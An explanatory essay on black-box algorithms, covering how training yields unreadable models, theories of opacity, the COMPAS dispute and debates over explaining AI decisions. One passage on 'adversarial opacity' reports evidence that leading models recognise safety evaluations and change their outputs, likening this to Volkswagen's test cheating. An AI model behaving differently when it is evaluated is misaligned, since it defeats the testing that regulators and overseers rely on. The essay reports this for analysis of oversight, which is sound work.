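# Black-box algorithms: governing learned systems that cannot be read, and teaching them ethical behaviour

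## How learning produces an algorithm that nobody can read

A black-box algorithm is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but how it turns one into the other is hidden from them or beyond their understanding. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and the language models behind chatbots are also black boxes. A system is opaque to a person who cannot understand how it works. Secrecy or a lack of technical training can cause this, but some systems are opaque even to the engineers who built them and have access to every file. This happens because the engineers wrote a procedure that adjusted numbers until the outputs were good, rather than working out themselves how to turn inputs into outputs.

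Here "black box" always means a system that cannot be read, but the term can also mean a flight recorder. According to Harvard Design Magazine's *black box*, it began in the Second World War as a name for primitive computers that guided British night bombers to their targets. The mathematician Norbert Wiener then applied it to any system whose inputs and outputs are accessible but whose workings are not. The flight recorder came later, from work that the Australian researcher David Warren began in 1954. Pasquale (2015) uses both senses in *The Black Box Society* to describe how companies record people's lives ever more closely, as a flight recorder logs a flight, while those people cannot tell how the companies use the data.

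### A rule, a formula and a network

Suppose a bank employee writes a rule for deciding which loan applications to approve. The rule approves anyone who earns more than 30,000 a year and has missed no payment in the last two years, so a refused applicant can see which condition they failed. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems hand-coded, and its examples include the software that checks eligibility for public benefits in Florida and Texas. A readable rule can still be a bad one. The paper gives the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may discriminate against women on maternity leave. A system with thousands of intersecting rules can also be too complex for any person to follow.

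The bank could instead fix only the shape of a formula and let its records of past loans supply the numbers:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands + 0.1 × years in current job − 0.9 × missed payments

The three weights (invented for this example) are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs. An applicant with an income of 40,000, five years in the job and two missed payments scores 1.6 + 0.5 − 1.8 = 0.3. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns that into an estimated 57% chance of repayment. With one missed payment instead of two, the score is 1.2 and the chance 77%. Nobody at the bank chose the figure 0.9, but a person can still see that each missed payment takes 0.9 off the score, whoever the applicant is. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool,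 which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect, is a model of this general kind. Rystrøm and colleagues note that auditors can inspect its coefficients and see which variables drive a high score.

The bank could instead use a small neural network that takes 20 facts about the applicant and passes them through two "hidden" layers of 100 units each to a single output. Each hidden unit multiplies every number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the products, adds a number called a bias, and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The first layer needs 20 × 100 weights and 100 biases, which makes 2,100 parameters. The second needs 100 × 100 weights and 100 biases, or 10,100 parameters. The output needs 100 weights and one bias, or 101 parameters, which brings the total to 12,301.

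None of these 12,301 numbers has a meaning of its own. A weight in the second layer multiplies the output of a first-layer unit, which already blends all 20 facts into a quantity nobody has a name for. Because units switch off when their result is negative, the effect of one more missed payment depends on which units are switched on, and that depends on the other 19 facts. The values are also partly arbitrary. If you double every number that feeds into a hidden unit and halve every weight that leads out of it, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, so a weight of 0.7 could equally have been 1.4. A clerk with a calculator could work through the 12,100 multiplications for one applicant, get the right output, and still be unable to explain it to the applicant.

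Banks and public bodies accept this because networks do better than simple formulas on some material, especially images and free text. Rystrøm and colleagues illustrate the problem with a recruitment tool that Amazon built and then scrapped. The company trained it on ten years of résumés. The tool marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, but an engineer could not point to any line in the system as the biased rule.

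### Supervised learning

The bank's 12,301 numbers would come from supervised learning, which means training a model to reproduce the correct answers attached to a set of examples. Each example is an old loan: the 20 facts are the input, and whether the borrower repaid is the correct answer, or label. Training starts with random parameters, so the first outputs are worthless. A loss function measures how far they are from the labels. Written x for an input, y for its label, θ for all the parameters together and f(x; θ) for the network's output, the average loss over n examples is

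L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty on a single example, small when output and label agree. The training program then works out, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Every parameter moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step.

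Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and computes f(x) = wx. w starts at 1, and the only training example is x = 2 with the label 6. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves w from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. Another step moves w to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.1, and further steps bring w close to 3. Training a network applies the same operation to all its parameters at once, many thousands of times, over batches of examples.

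Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "Nothing about the learning process is hidden". Researchers know the update equation and can record every weight and every gradient. The process is still hard to understand because it is so complex. Each parameter's step depends on the current values of the others, and nobody has yet found a simple description of the data. Simon and colleagues call present understanding "primitive" and describe methods found largely by trial and error. They expect a theory to emerge that would predict coarse statistics of training, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. For the mechanisms inside a particular trained network, they look to a different field, mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology. The theory they expect would not by itself explain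 why a bank's algorithm refused a particular applicant.

### Generalisation

A model could reach a loss of zero by storing every old loan and looking up the answer, but that would be useless to the bank, which cares about new applicants. Generalisation is how a trained system behaves on cases outside its training data. Developers usually measure it by holding back part of the data as a test set and scoring the finished model on that set.

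*From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) points out that researchers in mainstream machine learning normally use "generalisation" to mean performance on unseen inputs that are statistically similar to the training data, not on inputs outside the range of that data. A bank that trains and tests a model on loans from ten prosperous years may get an excellent test score, but that score is no evidence about how the model will rank applicants in a recession.

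It is less obvious why large networks generalise, since they have ample room to memorise. Researchers have shown that flexible models can fit labels that are pure noise, yet the same models predict well when the labels are real. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this behaviour also occurs in other kinds of model and can be explained. He reproduces it with a polynomial of order 150, which can pass through almost any set of points, by adding to the loss a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial then fits a straight line if the data lie on one, but still uses its higher-order terms to fit data that are noise. The penalty favours simple solutions without ruling out complex ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

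He ties the argument to a bound that learning theorists have had for decades. For a model h, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here R(h) is the expected error on new cases, R̂(h) the error on the n training examples, Δ the range of the error, and P(h) a weight given to the model in advance, higher for models with a short description. A researcher can use the size of the compressed model file as the length of the description. If a model trained on 100,000 past loans compresses to 1,000 bits, and each wrong prediction counts as 1, then with 95% confidence its error on new loans is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error. The small network above takes up 393,632 bits when stored uncompressed at 32 bits per parameter. The bound on its error is then above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Trained networks often compress well, which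 can bring the bound low enough to be useful.

Wilson and Simon's group disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and he lists the way networks form their own internal representations among their distinctive features. His bound covers only new cases drawn from the same source as the training examples. It limits how often a model will be wrong but does not show which applicants it will be wrong about.

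### Reinforcement learning

Supervised learning needs a correct answer for every example, and for many tasks nobody has those answers. If the bank wants a system to adjust existing customers' credit limits each month, it has no record of what each limit should have been. It can only see later how much it earned or lost.

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, and the state changes. For an agent that sets credit limits, the state is the customer's balance, payments and current limit, the action is to raise, lower or keep the limit, and the reward is the month's interest minus any loss. The reward function is the rule that assigns the reward, and the policy is the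 learned rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning in that its training signal comes from the environment's response to the agent's actions, not from labels.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as choosing the policy π that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

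V(s₀) = E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the steps t = 0 to T

In words, V is the total reward the agent can expect when it starts in state s₀ and follows π, with R(sₜ, aₜ) the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t becomes

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Murphy gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0 the agent is, in his word, "myopic" and considers only the immediate reward. The bank's agent would then raise limits whenever that increased this month's interest, ignoring the risk of a default next year.

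One common family of methods lets the agent act, adds up the rewards that follow, and adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high totals become more probable and actions followed by low totals less so. A reward measures only how well things went after the action the agent took, whereas a label identifies the right answer. A good month may have nothing to do with the last change of limit. The agent's actions also affect which states it meets next, so it partly produces its own training data.

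The bank in this example writes the reward function, which may be a single line, but not the policy. If the policy is a neural network, it is as unreadable as the loan model, and there is not even a set of approved examples to show what the bank intended.

### How developers train a language model

Developers of language models apply these methods in sequence to the same set of parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. This works like supervised learning, except that nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token. The resulting model continues text plausibly, but the continuation may not be helpful or true.

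Post-training turns this into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and receives a reward for each, either from an automatic check (whether the answer to a sum is correct, for example) or from a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes the post-training of two of IBM's pre-trained Granite 4.1 models. They have roughly 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger has about 650,000 times as many as the small loan network. The researchers first ran supervised fine-tuning on 4.4 million examples, going through the whole set three times and updating every parameter. They then ran five stages of reinforcement learning against a reward model, over about 169,000 prompts, and a short final stage on some 1,000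 pairs of better and worse replies.

Post-training is usually much smaller than pre-training. For Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pre-training and 45 billion in post-training, which is less than 1% as many. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) explains that pre-training took up most of the developers' time on the computing cluster and left room for only a light post-training phase, with a short stage of reinforcement learning at the end. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, since a small amount of post-training can change a model's manner completely. But in the Granite case, both the fine-tuning examples and the rewards ended up as small changes to billions of numbers that pre-training had already set, not as a separate list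 of instructions that someone could open and check.

Developers can also connect a language model to tools, such as a web browser or a company's databases, and let it work through a task in many steps. Rystrøm and colleagues call the result an agentic system. Its parameters are no easier to read, and its outputs are now actions taken through those tools.

### Who may need to understand the system

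The developer designs and trains the system, and the deployer, such as a bank, hospital or government agency, uses it. A bank that trains its own loan model is both. With language models the two are usually different organisations, which can lead to failures like one that Rystrøm and colleagues describe. New York City launched a chatbot, built on outside companies' models, to advise business owners on regulations, and it wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city was responsible for the advice even though it had not trained the models, and it had not tested the chatbot enough on the city's own rules.

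A regulator needs to know whether a system meets the law, usually across many cases and many firms. An auditor tests a system against a stated standard and reports the result. How much the auditor can learn depends on access. Black-box access allows only queries, while white-box access also covers the parameters, the code and the training. The developer has white-box access from the start, but the loan network shows that someone can have all the numbers without understanding them.

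The person affected typically sees one output and needs to know whether it was a mistake and what would change it. Pasquale describes a borrower whose bad credit score may cost him hundreds of thousands of dollars, and who will never understand exactly how the lender's supplier calculated the score.

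## Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity as different kinds of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, technical illiteracy, and the complexity of machine learning at scale. Many later writers have built on her list.

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best way to make a system transparent depends on why it is opaque. The legal scholar Chesterman, in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, argues that secrecy and lack of expertise pose no new problem for the law. A court can order a company to disclose its method, and judges regularly call on experts to explain technical material. Neither step helps when even the experts cannot understand the system. Society must then find new kinds of explanation, accept some machine decisions without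 one, or keep machines out of certain decisions.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes secrecy about whether a scoring system exists from secrecy about how it works. Many consumers have never heard of the companies that score them, because those companies sell to other businesses. These consumers need to be told that a score exists before they can ask how it works. Companies may withhold the details because the scoring method is a valuable trade secret, or because applicants who knew the rules could manipulate their answers. But applicants who stop missing payments after learning that missed payments count heavily have not cheated, because they have become better risks.

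### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them in practice. They name four mathematical properties that affect this: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. A linear model's output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. A continuous model has no sudden jumps, and a model's dimensionality is its number of variables. The loan score in the previous section has three variables and is linear, monotonic and continuous, so a person can predict what one more missed payment will do. The hand-written rule with a cut-off at an income of 30,000 is discontinuous but still easy to follow. The small loan network takes 20 variables and is not linear. Its training does not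 guarantee that it is monotonic, so an extra missed payment might raise the score of some unusual applicant.

A model can also be easy to follow and still make no sense. If the bank added 0.3 to the score of everyone who applied before noon, any applicant could do the sum, but nobody could say why early applicants repay more often. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive rather than counterintuitive, because people have no expectation for it to contradict. The problem is common in machine learning because much of its value lies in finding patterns that people would miss.

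Describing the rules more clearly deals with inscrutability, but people cannot judge from the description alone whether a strange rule is acceptable. To judge this, Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Selbst and Barocas doubt that insisting on causes instead of correlations would help much, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as elaborate and unexpected.

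A bad rule can also seem intuitive. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes a hypothetical credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. The pattern is easy to explain, since people with higher incomes tend to buy better clothes. But clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could defeat the model by renting a suit.

### Seeing every step without understanding the result

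The clerk with a calculator in the loan example had every weight in the network but could not explain the result. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The same process may therefore be opaque to a customer but not to an engineer, or opaque this year but not next year. This definition does not settle whether the network is opaque to the clerk, because the answer depends on which elements count as relevant. Durán and Formanek revised the definition in 2018 to refer to the steps of the justification. Under their version, the network is opaque to the clerk, who has every step of the calculation but no justification for the result.

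Humphreys also suggested that slowing a computation down enough to examine each step would make it transparent. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is not the difficulty, because even a simple program runs too fast to watch, and people can study its logs afterwards. A long program may have more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, and a person who did check them all might still not see how they combine to produce the result.

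Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and a system can have any one of them without the others. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run of the program, including the data and hardware involved.

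Her examples from science show why the differences matter. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same model through two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. They knew the algorithm, but the code did not carry it out correctly. When cosmic rays corrupt data from a balloon-borne telescope, both the algorithm and the code may be correct, and only a record of that particular run can reveal the fault.

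Machine learning involves a training algorithm and the algorithm that training produces. Engineers wrote the training algorithm and know it well. They can trace how each unit of a finished network responds to a given input, so they have some structural transparency. But they usually lack functional transparency, because they do not know the general rules by which the network classifies an image or scores an applicant.

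### What data may reveal later

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies opacity by who is unable to know the reasons for a decision and whether that could change. Opacity is shallow when an institution could find out the reasons but does not share them with the person affected. In standard opacity, the experts do not know the reasons either. In deep opacity, even the best analysts cannot possibly know them. "Deep" here does not refer to the number of layers in a network.

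His main example is privacy. Suppose a bank wants to publish its loan records without names. It can test whether current methods would identify anyone, but it cannot know what a future method might reveal, or what someone might learn by combining the records with other data. The bank therefore cannot justify a promise of anonymity, and a customer who agrees to the release cannot know what it might reveal about him.

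Disclosure and expert analysis do not solve this, so Müller looks to ways of collecting less identifiable data. In one method, a random half of the respondents answer truthfully and the other half answer at random. If a bank asks 1,000 customers whether they have ever gambled with borrowed money and 400 say yes, about 250 of those come from the 500 customers answering at random. The remaining 150 come from the 500 truthful customers, which gives an estimate of 30%. The bank can therefore estimate the rate without being able to tell from a "yes" whether that customer gambled.

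The border between standard and deep opacity is less clear than the names suggest. Müller describes both as limits on what experts can learn even after research. Better methods might one day reduce standard opacity by explaining networks that nobody can explain now. Deep opacity is more lasting because new methods make it worse. Each one may extract information that the data's owner thought was safe.

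### COMPAS, a secret score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and American courts have used it in bail and sentencing decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes it as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if given access. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the method as a trade secret.

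In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. The trial judge had ruled out probation because of the defendant's high score. As Chesterman recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that other, independent factors supported it and that the score was "not determinative". For future cases, the court required a "written advisement" about the method's secrecy and limited accuracy, but it did not order the company to disclose the formula. A judge who reads the advisement still cannot tell whether a particular score is too high or too low.

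The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS without access to its formula by comparing scores with later arrests. Among people who were not arrested again, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Kroll points out that this could cause lasting harm, because a court may demand unnecessary bail and a person held in jail finds it harder to prepare a defence.

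Northpointe defended a different standard of fairness, under which a score should indicate the same risk whoever receives it. The two standards conflict when arrest rates differ between groups. In an invented example, a tool labels people in two groups of 1,000 as high or low risk, and police later arrest 500 people in group A and 400 in group B. In both groups, police arrest 70% of the people labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk. For this to happen, the tool must label 600 people in group A and 400 in group B as high risk. Of the 500 people in group A who are not arrested, 180 (36%) were labelled high risk, compared with 120 of 600 (20%) in group B.

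The general relationship follows from counting the people in each category:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the group's arrest rate, v is the share of high-risk labels that turn out right, and m is the share of people later arrested whom the tool had labelled low-risk. If two groups have different values of p but the same v, they cannot also have the same false alarm rate and the same m, unless the tool raises no false alarms. In the example, m is 16% for group A and 30% for group B, so the tool also misses a larger share of group B's later arrests. Kroll therefore calls the gap that ProPublica found a mathematical consequence of the arrest rates and the requirement that scores mean the same for everyone.

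That leaves open which standard a court should use. A judge who wants to know what a score indicates about a defendant has reason to prefer Northpointe's, while a defendant who would never have reoffended has reason to care about the false alarm rate. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Creel notes that if police are more likely to arrest members of one race for the same conduct, that bias enters the data behind the score. She treats this as a lack of run transparency, because neither the formula nor the code would reveal it.

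Dressel and Farid's 2018 study cast doubt on whether a secret tool was necessary. It found that untrained volunteers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, as did a simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. This does not prove that COMPAS uses a similar formula, but it suggests that courts would lose little accuracy by switching to one that everyone can read. Rost concludes that forced disclosure would remove most of the problem of legitimacy. Disclosure would let a defendant check the calculation and challenge a wrong input, but it would not settle the dispute over fairness or correct the arrest records.

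### A language model with published weights

Olmo 3 has only one of Burrell's three forms of opacity, the one that comes from complexity. Its developers have published the parameters, training data and code, so unlike with COMPAS, there is no trade secret for a court to lift. An expert can run the model, record the response of every unit and reproduce an answer exactly, which gives nearly complete run transparency. But even the expert cannot state the rules that determine the model's output.

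Publication still lets researchers search the training data for a document, change the parameters to see what happens, or retrain the model on different data, all without the developer's permission. Outsiders would struggle to do any of this with a model that a company offers only through a chat window. Müller's deep opacity probably applies to published models too, since nobody can promise that a future method will not extract personal information from parameters that people have already downloaded.

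People can also learn to deal with an undisclosed system. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) gives the example of drivers who worked out how to exploit surge pricing on ride-hailing apps without seeing Uber's algorithm. The drivers could observe prices repeatedly and change their behaviour in response, whereas a defendant usually receives one score and cannot experiment in this way.

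### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll thinks it is a category error to call any system wholly inscrutable. People build or buy software for a purpose, and whoever puts it to use has judged it good enough for the job. A bank that lets a neural network decide on loans had grounds, good or bad, and a regulator can demand to know them even if nobody can interpret the network's weights. The regulator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the developers considered and how they know that the system meets its goals. Test results and records of what happened to applicants provide further evidence. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to use a system without adequate grounds. He compares this with medicine, where a doctor cannot foresee every outcome but must still meet a standard of care.

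The argument works well for COMPAS. Requiring scores to mean the same for everyone was a design decision, and it explains the gap in error rates better than a list of coefficients would. The argument also works for much of what went wrong with Amazon's recruitment tool. Amazon could answer for its choice of training data, and withdraw the tool, without finding the biased rule in the parameters.

Language models are a harder case. Kroll takes his examples of good practice partly from fields such as aviation, where engineers start with a property that must always hold and design the machine to ensure it. If a pilot's control must always move a flap, they may fit several actuators so that one can fail safely. Developers do not derive a language model's parameters from a required property. Training a model to predict the next token does not ensure correct advice on employment law, and later training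 on good replies covers only a sample of the questions people will ask. New York City could have required its business chatbot to agree with the city's rules and tested it far more thoroughly, and Kroll would be right to call the failure careless. Yet a chatbot that answered a thousand test questions correctly could still get the next one wrong, and its design records would not show which questions it would get wrong.

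Kroll argues that people can review, manage and constrain even behaviour that nobody foresaw, and that those who apply machine learning carelessly have chosen the resulting obscurity. This is a good argument about responsibility, since it prevents a company from blaming its algorithm, but it does not help anyone predict what the system will do in a new situation. If a task requires such prediction, his own standard implies that nobody should use a language model for it unless they can show by other means that it is safe enough.

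### Opacity between a regulator and a regulated system

A regulator may also face obstacles that come from its own institutions or from the way a system reacts to inspection. Rost compares six arrangements for overseeing powerful technology, from sentencing tools to the voluntary promises of AI companies, and proposes six forms of opacity. One is commercial secrecy, as with the sentencing tool COMPAS. Another is complexity at the scale of a whole agency. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its staff can review any one of them, but the total strains an agency that has lost about 15% of its workforce. Setting priorities helps, but it leaves some devices without close review.

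What Rost calls regulatory opacity arises between a law and its application. The EU's AI Act uses terms such as "fairness" and "human oversight", and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC translate them into technical specifications. Someone could understand both the law and the AI system and still not know how those specifications define "fairness". The remedy is to open up the process of writing standards. Epistemic opacity is a lack of suitable ways to check a system. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but an AI evaluator can show only that a model has a dangerous ability, not that it lacks one.

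Adversarial opacity occurs when a system behaves differently under examination. Rost cites evidence that leading models can recognise safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs. Companies have deliberately built such behaviour before. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote code to cheat emissions tests and that Uber made a version of its app to spot likely regulators. An investigator who obtained that code could find the lines responsible. A language model may have no such lines, so an evaluator with the weights and training logs may still be unable to tell how the model will behave in use. Disclosure fails here partly because of the complexity Burrell described.

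Rost's last form, self-referential opacity, exists when a company sets its own safety standards, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. More disclosure by the company would not change this, because there would still be no outside body with the authority to object.

Rost presents these forms as hypotheses based on one person's ratings. The most capable systems in the sample also tend to have the weakest institutions overseeing them, so the comparison cannot show whether capability or weak oversight causes the trouble. Rost is also inconsistent about epistemic opacity, grouping it with the forms that institutional change can reduce but writing that no institutional reform could make AI capabilities countable. The FDA's strong ratings for accountability and correction suggest that institutions matter a good deal. The agency can recall a device or require changes to it without needing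 to understand the device's internal workings.

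## Whether opaque decisions need explaining, and what explanations show

The usual case for explaining the outputs of a black-box algorithm is a short argument:

1. People need the reasons for a decision if it affects them or if they have to answer for it.
2. A black-box algorithm does not supply those reasons.
3. Explanation methods can supply them.

So a bank, hospital or court that uses such a system should attach explanations to its outputs. Few people dispute that the reasons for a black box's particular output are hidden, but some critics deny that people always need reasons, and others doubt that explanation methods provide them. Most of these methods give post hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output.

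### Accuracy without reasons

Defenders of black boxes in medicine argue that when knowledge of causes is patchy, doctors should trust a careful test of results more than a good explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. Some treatments with persuasive theories behind them have failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

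*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that several authors have called putting interpretability before accuracy a possible "lethal prejudice", because a hospital that picks a less accurate model so that staff can read it puts patients at risk. The paper replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. That preference alone would not justify extra missed diagnoses, but it matters if clinicians ignore a system they cannot follow, because its accuracy then does not help patients.

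Both sides cite a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide who should get intensive care could have turned away the patients who needed it most. The researchers preferred less accurate models in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

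Defenders of black boxes reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal treatment, which was all its data could support. The mistake would have been to use it to predict who would die without that treatment. They are right, but a high score on held-out patients would not have revealed the mismatch, because the same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way. Somebody had to find it by reading the model or by thinking hard about the data beforehand.

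Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when doctors may trust a system they cannot follow, which they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing an output if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a black box calculates doses of chemotherapy, for example, its developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only an artefact of its simplifications. The system's past successes and failures also count as evidence, as does the judgement of experts.

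Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem to another algorithm. If a second algorithm draws a heat map to show why the first one diagnosed a melanoma, the doctor has to trust the second algorithm, which she cannot follow either. This is a fair warning about heat maps, but it does not apply to explanations whose claims anyone can check by running the original system again.

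Even a reliable output does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Two doctors who both put safety first may respond differently to its prediction. One gives antibiotics at once because the infection could kill the baby, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

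Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that a black box can hide such value judgements. For example, a recommended course of chemotherapy may reflect a view about how much pain a longer life is worth, and patients cannot disagree with that view if they cannot see it.

Véliz and colleagues add that a reliable system can become unreliable over time. Suppose a factory pollutes one district, and a system learns, correctly, to read doubtful scans from that district as serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep reading the scans the same way, and patients may have unnecessary operations. The error is hard to spot because once surgeons have removed a tumour, nobody can tell that it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. Aspirin does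 not have this problem because its mechanism stays the same.

The factory example supports repeated testing at least as much as it supports explanation. But if an explanation named the district as a major factor, a doctor who knew about the closure would have a reason to ask for a new test. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

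### The standard that people meet

Human decisions are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) ask why a machine should have to reveal more than a judge or a loan officer does. They quote a researcher as saying that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds of meeting an applicant, so a well-groomed applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one. If asked, the loan officer will give other reasons and may believe them, because people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards.

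Zerilli and colleagues object to standards like the one a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". It accepted that this requirement might delay the use of neural networks. Judges and doctors cannot give a full explanation either if it has to include the process that led to the decision.

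As an alternative, Zerilli and colleagues turn to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explanations of behaviour in terms of physics, design, and beliefs and desires. If a friend asks why Mary stayed at home on a Saturday night, he wants to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, rather than what her neurons were doing. Such an explanation gives a few important factors that account for her staying in instead of going out. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to work in a similar way. They support a right to an explanation but doubt that it should require an account of a system's internal machinery.

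There is some evidence that people do apply a double standard. Bonezzi (2022) reports that in three experiments people appeared to demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

The double standard might still be justified. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that even if black boxes are at least as transparent as people, that does not make them transparent enough. Human thought processes evolved slowly and are much the same from person to person, so people know roughly what to expect from them. Developers train algorithms on very different data, for different goals, and change them quickly. A black box may therefore discriminate in new ways and hide it in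 new ways, whereas a prejudiced official will discriminate in predictable ways.

Zerilli and colleagues are more optimistic about bias in machines. A developer can retrain a face recognition system on more varied faces, whereas evidence often fails to change a prejudiced person's mind. That advantage depends on someone noticing the bias first. Hill offers no measurements, and he makes human judgement sound safer than it is. But the scale at which models are used supports his conclusion. An applicant refused by one loan officer can try another, but a bank's model treats the same application the same way at every branch.

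### Contesting a decision

The comparison with aspirin is weakest for decisions like loans. A patient can tell whether the pain has stopped, but when a bank refuses a loan, neither the applicant nor the bank finds out whether she would have repaid it. The bank's records show how accurate the model is for people who received loans, but they give her little information about the refusal.

Her file may also contain a mistake. In the earlier loan example, one fewer missed payment would have raised the applicant's estimated chance of repaying from 57% to 77%. If a clerk typed 2 instead of 1, she can correct the error only if she learns that the bank counted missed payments and how many it counted. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that typing errors seem to be common with the sentencing tool COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.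 If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

None of this requires the bank to publish its model. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017), the starting point is full disclosure to the public of the data, the model and how an institution uses it. The paper then considers the costs:

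- Personal information in the training data could leak.
- People could game the system. If tax evaders knew that certain occupations or large gifts to charity attracted inspections, they would stop mentioning them.
- A published model that treated race or religion as a sign of risk would stigmatise whole groups.
- Companies could lose their advantage over competitors.

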